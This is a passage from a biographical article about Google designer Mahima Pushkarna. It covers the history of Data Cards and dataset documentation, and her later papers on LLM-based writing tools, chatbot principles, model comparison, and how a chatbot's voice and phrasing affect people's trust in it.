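Because the form stores answers in a standard structure, Gehrmann and colleagues could compare them across datasets. In 20 cards, the writers ruled out personal information or considered it unlikely, and in 10 they considered it likely or certain. But readers could not safely compare these answers, because the writers of two cards in the first group reported no personal information on the grounds that the text was public, while several datasets in the second group also contained only public text. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that people were confused about what counts as personal information.

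Hugging Face's dataset cards resemble Data Cards but have different origins. In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) describe how they developed these cards and GEM's first template from Model Cards and Data Statements, a 2018 format for language data. They mention the Playbook only as related work. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset card* also credits Model Cards for the idea. Zaldivar was an author of both Model Cards and Data Cards, so Model Cards is a common ancestor of the two dataset formats.

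The Hugging Face version marks empty sections "More Information Needed", so readers can tell that an answer is missing and other people can add it later. This label would have helped with the "N/A" answers in Google's cards.

Google's work may well have influenced the defence office, but this is harder to establish. JAIC's *Enabling AI with Data Cards*, a post from September 2021, announced that the office had "recently adopted the industry-proven use of data cards" and was developing a process for them. The post doesn't mention Google or the Playbook. It lists dataset summaries and labelling methods among the contents, but also a model's performance and biases, which belong in a Model Card. JAIC's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), later published its own templates. CDAO's *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* attributes them to a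 2022 report by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

### The Playbook today

The Playbook is still online, but by August 2026 Google Research's website for it carried a notice describing it as "one historical example" of how to document datasets, which "may not reflect current approaches to Data Cards". The wording suggests that people still make Data Cards in some form, but the notice does not describe the newer approaches. The notice also gives 2022 as the year the Playbook was drafted, a year after the first version and the FAccT workshop.

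In November 2025 the GitHub page still described the Playbook as under active development. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the code to 31 May 2024, but its record ends in August 2024.

### Whether documentation gets written and helps

McMillan-Major and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of machine-learning projects in India, Africa and the United States to support the case for better documentation. In that survey, Sambasivan and colleagues found that poor documentation helped cause harmful chains of data problems in 20% of the 53 cases. People wasted time on the wrong data, and some had to abandon data they could no longer use.

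Writing documentation can also uncover faults in a dataset. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite the example of Bandy and Vincent, who found several thousand duplicate books and a heavy skew towards certain genres while writing a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection used to train language models. Finding these problems required investigating the data, and people who copied answers from an older document would have missed them.

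Popular datasets seem more likely to have complete cards. James Zou of Stanford University and his co-authors analysed all 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face for a paper published in 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every recommended section filled in, but completion varied widely with the number of downloads. Popular datasets may have better-funded makers, or more users willing to fill the gaps, so the pattern doesn't show that a good card attracts users. A completed section may also be inaccurate, and a download doesn't show that anyone read the card.

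McMillan-Major and colleagues favour documentation but warn that it can also do harm. An outdated card can lead people to make bad decisions. Compulsory forms can make publishing harder for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers. Authors may also use a description of the damage their work could do as an excuse for not preventing it.

Pushkarna and Zaldivar conceded that the Playbook is "not a comprehensive solution for fairness, accountability, or transparency in itself". Its six-monthly reviews are a reasonable way to deal with outdated cards, if a team has time for them. The Playbook is less useful to researchers with little money, because many of its activities assume that a team can gather engineers, reviewers and future readers in one room, which is much easier at Google than in a three-person laboratory.

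## Research on language models and her present role, 2022 to 2026

Data Cards describe the data that goes into a model. From 2022, Pushkarna's published work focused more on models' output and how people use it. Most of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write. She and colleagues at Google wrote papers on how people write with these models, correct them, compare them and decide whether to trust them. She is not the first author of any of these papers, and the author lists don't show what she contributed.

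### LaMPost, an email editor for people with dyslexia

Many adults with dyslexia have trouble with spelling, tone or the order of their ideas. Earlier software mostly helped with spelling and finding words. *LaMPost* (Goodman, Buehler and colleagues, 2022) described an email editor meant to help with tone and the order of ideas. Steven Goodman of the University of Washington led the paper, and Meredith Ringel Morris of Google is its last author. Pushkarna is among the 16 people listed alphabetically between them.

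The editor sent the user's text to LaMDA, a Google language model, with a few examples of the desired response. The editor could outline the main idea of each paragraph and propose a subject line, suggest changes to a passage, or rewrite it to follow an instruction such as "to be more formal".

Nineteen adults with dyslexia tried it in 75-minute remote sessions, using it for emails they intended to write. They rated its usefulness at 5.53 out of 7 on average. Rewriting was the favourite of the three features, and nine people called it the most useful. Thirteen agreed that it was useful, though the team counted the midpoint of the scale as agreement.

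The model also invented details. One rewritten email included a "nice patio" the writer had never mentioned, and another referred to a Facebook post by the writer, who never used Facebook. Because so many results were poor, the editor offered up to 15 alternatives at a time, which gave people who find reading hard much more to read. Twelve participants said there were too many. One man, who needed more help with tone than most, was also poorly placed to notice when that help was wrong. He said that professional, casual and romantic versions of the same statement would all look the same to him, so he would accept whatever the system offered.

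Goodman and colleagues concluded that the best models of early 2022 were not ready for this job. LaMDA is long out of date, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models. But the man would have the same difficulty with a better model, because he would still have to take its judgement of tone on trust.

The team also tested whether people responded differently when they knew they were using AI. The researchers told nine participants that the editor was "AI-powered" and the other ten only that it was "enhanced". The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found it or how much in control they felt. With groups this small, the test could detect only a large difference, so the paper's statement that awareness of the AI "had no effect" is too strong.

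### ConstitutionMaker

People who correct a chatbot usually have to repeat the correction in their next conversation. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis et al., 2023) presents a tool that turns such feedback into lasting written rules, called principles, and adds them to the instructions the chatbot receives at every turn. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a method in which a model rewrites answers that break a set of principles and then trains on the improved versions. ConstitutionMaker changes only the instructions, not the model. Savvas Petridis wrote the paper with Ben Wedin, James Wexler, Aaron Donsbach, Pushkarna, Nitesh Goyal, Carrie Cai and Michael Terry.

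The team first watched eight designers and engineers write principles without help. The participants often knew at once that they disliked an answer, but had trouble saying why and even more trouble turning the reason into a rule. The people who filled in Data Cards had similarly struggled to put what they knew into words.

ConstitutionMaker shows three possible answers at each turn, and the user can praise, criticise or rewrite one. For praise and criticism, the tool offers three reasons, and the user can pick one or write another. A language model then converts the reason into a principle, which the user can edit.

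One participant was designing a holiday-planning chatbot and told it she wanted to spend a week in Japan. It immediately produced a complete seven-day itinerary, and she criticized the response in writing for ignoring the user's interests. The tool turned her criticism of that one answer into a general principle telling the chatbot to ask users about their interests when they mention a location, before giving them an itinerary.

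Fourteen professionals from a large technology company spent 20 minutes with this tool and 20 with a basic version, which showed one answer at a time and left them to write the principles themselves. Twelve preferred the full tool. Except for the last row, the figures below are average ratings out of 7:

| Measure | Full tool | Basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Principles guide the chatbot effectively | 5.79 | 4.00 |
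| Easy to turn feedback into principles | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| Quick and efficient | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 3.00 | 5.21 |
| Principles written per chatbot | 6.78 | 4.42 |

However, more principles are not necessarily better. Of the 95 that people produced with the full tool, 40 came from praise, and for 37 of those the user picked a ready-made reason, so some may reflect what the software offered more than what the user wanted. With criticism, people wrote their own reason in 20 of 28 cases. Nobody tested whether the resulting chatbots worked better for other people.

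Some principles also backfired. One participant liked that the chatbot asked several questions before recommending a destination, and chose a reason that praised it for asking about the budget. With the resulting principle, the chatbot asked only about the budget. Another participant, using the basic version, wrote a rule requiring at least ten recommendations and later another requiring exactly one, and the chatbot alternated between them. Petridis and colleagues suggest having a model check principles for conflicts. Such checks would matter more if several people were writing the principles.

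### LLM Comparator

Developers who change a language model need to know whether it has improved. Tasks such as writing an email or explaining code usually have no single correct answer, and paying people to judge thousands of answers is expensive. Many teams therefore ask a third model which of two models' answers is better. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for examining these judgements. Pushkarna was one of its ten authors, along with Wexler and Ian Tenney, who had worked with her on earlier tools.

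In the system they describe, the judging model rates each pair of answers several times, from 1.5 ("A is much better") to −1.5 ("B is much better"), and the software averages the ratings. A wins if the average is above 0.3, B wins if it is below −0.3, and anything in between is a tie. Suppose that four of six ratings are "A is better", worth 1 each, and two are "B is better", worth −1 each. The average is

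(4 × 1 + 2 × (−1)) / 6 ≈ 0.33,

so A just wins. Over a whole set of questions, this produces a figure such as a 56% win rate, but developers told the team that they wanted to know what lay behind it.

LLM Comparator puts the answers in a table beside charts that help users see when one model does better, why, and how the answers differ. It breaks the scores down by type of request, such as coding or email, and groups the judge's stated reasons under headings such as "is more concise". It also counts phrases that one model uses far more than the other, and lets users write their own tests, for instance for bulleted lists.

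More than 400 people at Google used the tool in its first three months, to analyse over 1,000 comparisons. The team then watched six colleagues use it on their own recent work. One noticed that their model answered a coding question with code alone, while the older model added an explanation. This participant filtered for coding requests and found more cases, and the judge's reasons mentioned clear explanations far more often for the older model. Another participant started from a category with an unusually high win rate, looked into a group of reasons about conciseness, and found some answers that were too short.

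The wide use suggests that the tool met a need, but the study did not compare it with the spreadsheets people had used before. The tool also relies on several layers of models. One judges the answers, another summarises the judge's reasons and another names the groups, and Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping can go wrong. The reasons the judge writes may also not be what determined its rating. One participant read individual answers because the judge is not always right. The tool makes this checking easier if people look beyond the charts.

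The paper appeared at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, in May 2024. *Token Signatures of Code* (2026), on differences in how models write code, cites both the CHI version and a journal version from the same year.

### Why people believe a chatbot

The way a system presents an answer can also make the answer more credible. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested two features, a voice and the word "I", that might lead people to attribute human qualities to a system, which is called anthropomorphism. Pushkarna was second author, after Michelle Cohn and before Gbolahan Olanubi, Joseph Moran, Daniel Padgett, Zion Mengesha and Courtney Heldreth. This paper also appeared at CHI in 2024.

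The 2,165 participants, all in the United States, put 20 fixed questions to what looked like a chatbot. It gave everyone the same scripted information on health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. About half the participants only read the answers, while the rest also heard a computer-generated female voice read them aloud. In each group, the answers began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half.

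The voice made the system seem slightly more human. The reported coefficient is 0.36 on a scale that runs to 25. If the researchers coded the two conditions as +1 and −1, as is usual for their method, the gap between them was about 0.7 points. The voice also led people to rate the answers as more accurate overall, though this effect was smaller for answers about medications and careers. It did not change how trustworthy people found the system as a whole, and it had no general effect on whether they said they would check an answer elsewhere or on how risky they thought an error would be.

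The word "I" did not make the system seem more human and had no overall effect on trust. When the system used "I", people rated its answers about medications as more accurate and less risky, but its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may make the system sound like an expert on medications but like someone giving an opinion on careers, though they call the expert explanation speculative. People may also have stopped noticing an opening phrase they saw 20 times.

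People who found the system more human also found it more trustworthy. This doesn't show that one caused the other, and the two measures overlap because the human-likeness questionnaire included a rating of competence.

The authors recommend using a voice only when the model is likely to be right. Otherwise, the voice should sound uncertain and the system should name its sources. The main result supports this advice reasonably well, since the voice raised confidence in answers that were no more accurate. But the experiment did not compare correct answers with wrong ones, so it does not show whether a voice makes people worse at spotting mistakes. The authors also advise designers to consider alternatives to "I", but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect on medications was the opposite of the effect on careers.

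More recent work suggests that the chatbot's manner matters too. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues studied more than 2,000 interactions for *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026). They found that warmth and apparent understanding of the user predicted both how human a chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not human-likeness, so people may come to trust a system without seeing it as more human. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of design choices, warns that human-like language raises expectations and may make people angrier when the system fails.

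### Differences between generations

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project, appeared in *Frontiers in Cognition* on 20 July 2026. It compares age groups by reanalysing data from 1,485 of the original 2,165 participants, rather than reporting a second experiment. Mark Díaz and Joscelin Cooper joined most of the original authors, and Pushkarna was again second author. Google Research lists the paper under an earlier title, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), with 1,530 participants.

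Generation Z, then aged 18 to 26, rated the system as less human and less trustworthy than older groups did, and its answers as less accurate. The voice had much the same effect at every age, so young people's greater scepticism did not protect them from it. According to the earlier abstract, baby boomers were more likely to check answers about medications and health disorders, while Generation Z was more likely to check answers about cooking.

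A single survey can't show whether young people were sceptical because of their age or because of when they grew up. The age bands imply that the survey took place in about 2023, when chatbots were new to most participants. The paper contains at least one error, a mean age of 24.7 for millennials aged 27 to 42.

More recent polling shows a smaller gap on a different question. Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 14% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on society, two percentage points below the average for all ages. People can be pessimistic about AI's effect on society and still believe what a chatbot tells them about antibiotics.

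### Job titles and present role

Pushkarna was a senior interaction designer at PAIR in June 2022, according to Klimenko. Her 2024 profile for Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, gave her title as "Senior UX Designer, People + AI Research, Responsible AI", the latest dated title in the public record.

Her Google Research profile lists her as a "UX Designer at Google AI", but the profile is undated and probably old. Much of its text, including a line about helping doctors diagnose cancer, matches her 2019 UXPA Boston biography. Only the list of publications is clearly more recent.

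The 2026 paper lists Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, among its authors' affiliations. This affiliation is probably Pushkarna's, because it comes third in the list, after two that match Cohn's in the 2024 paper, and *LLM Comparator* also placed her in Cambridge. If so, she was still at Google in 2026 but had moved from Google Research to DeepMind, perhaps along with her team. The affiliation does not indicate her job title.

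She does not appear as a "design lead" in any of these sources, so it is unclear whether she has held that title. Her interview with Klimenko and her public biographies include no views on wider AI safety or governance.
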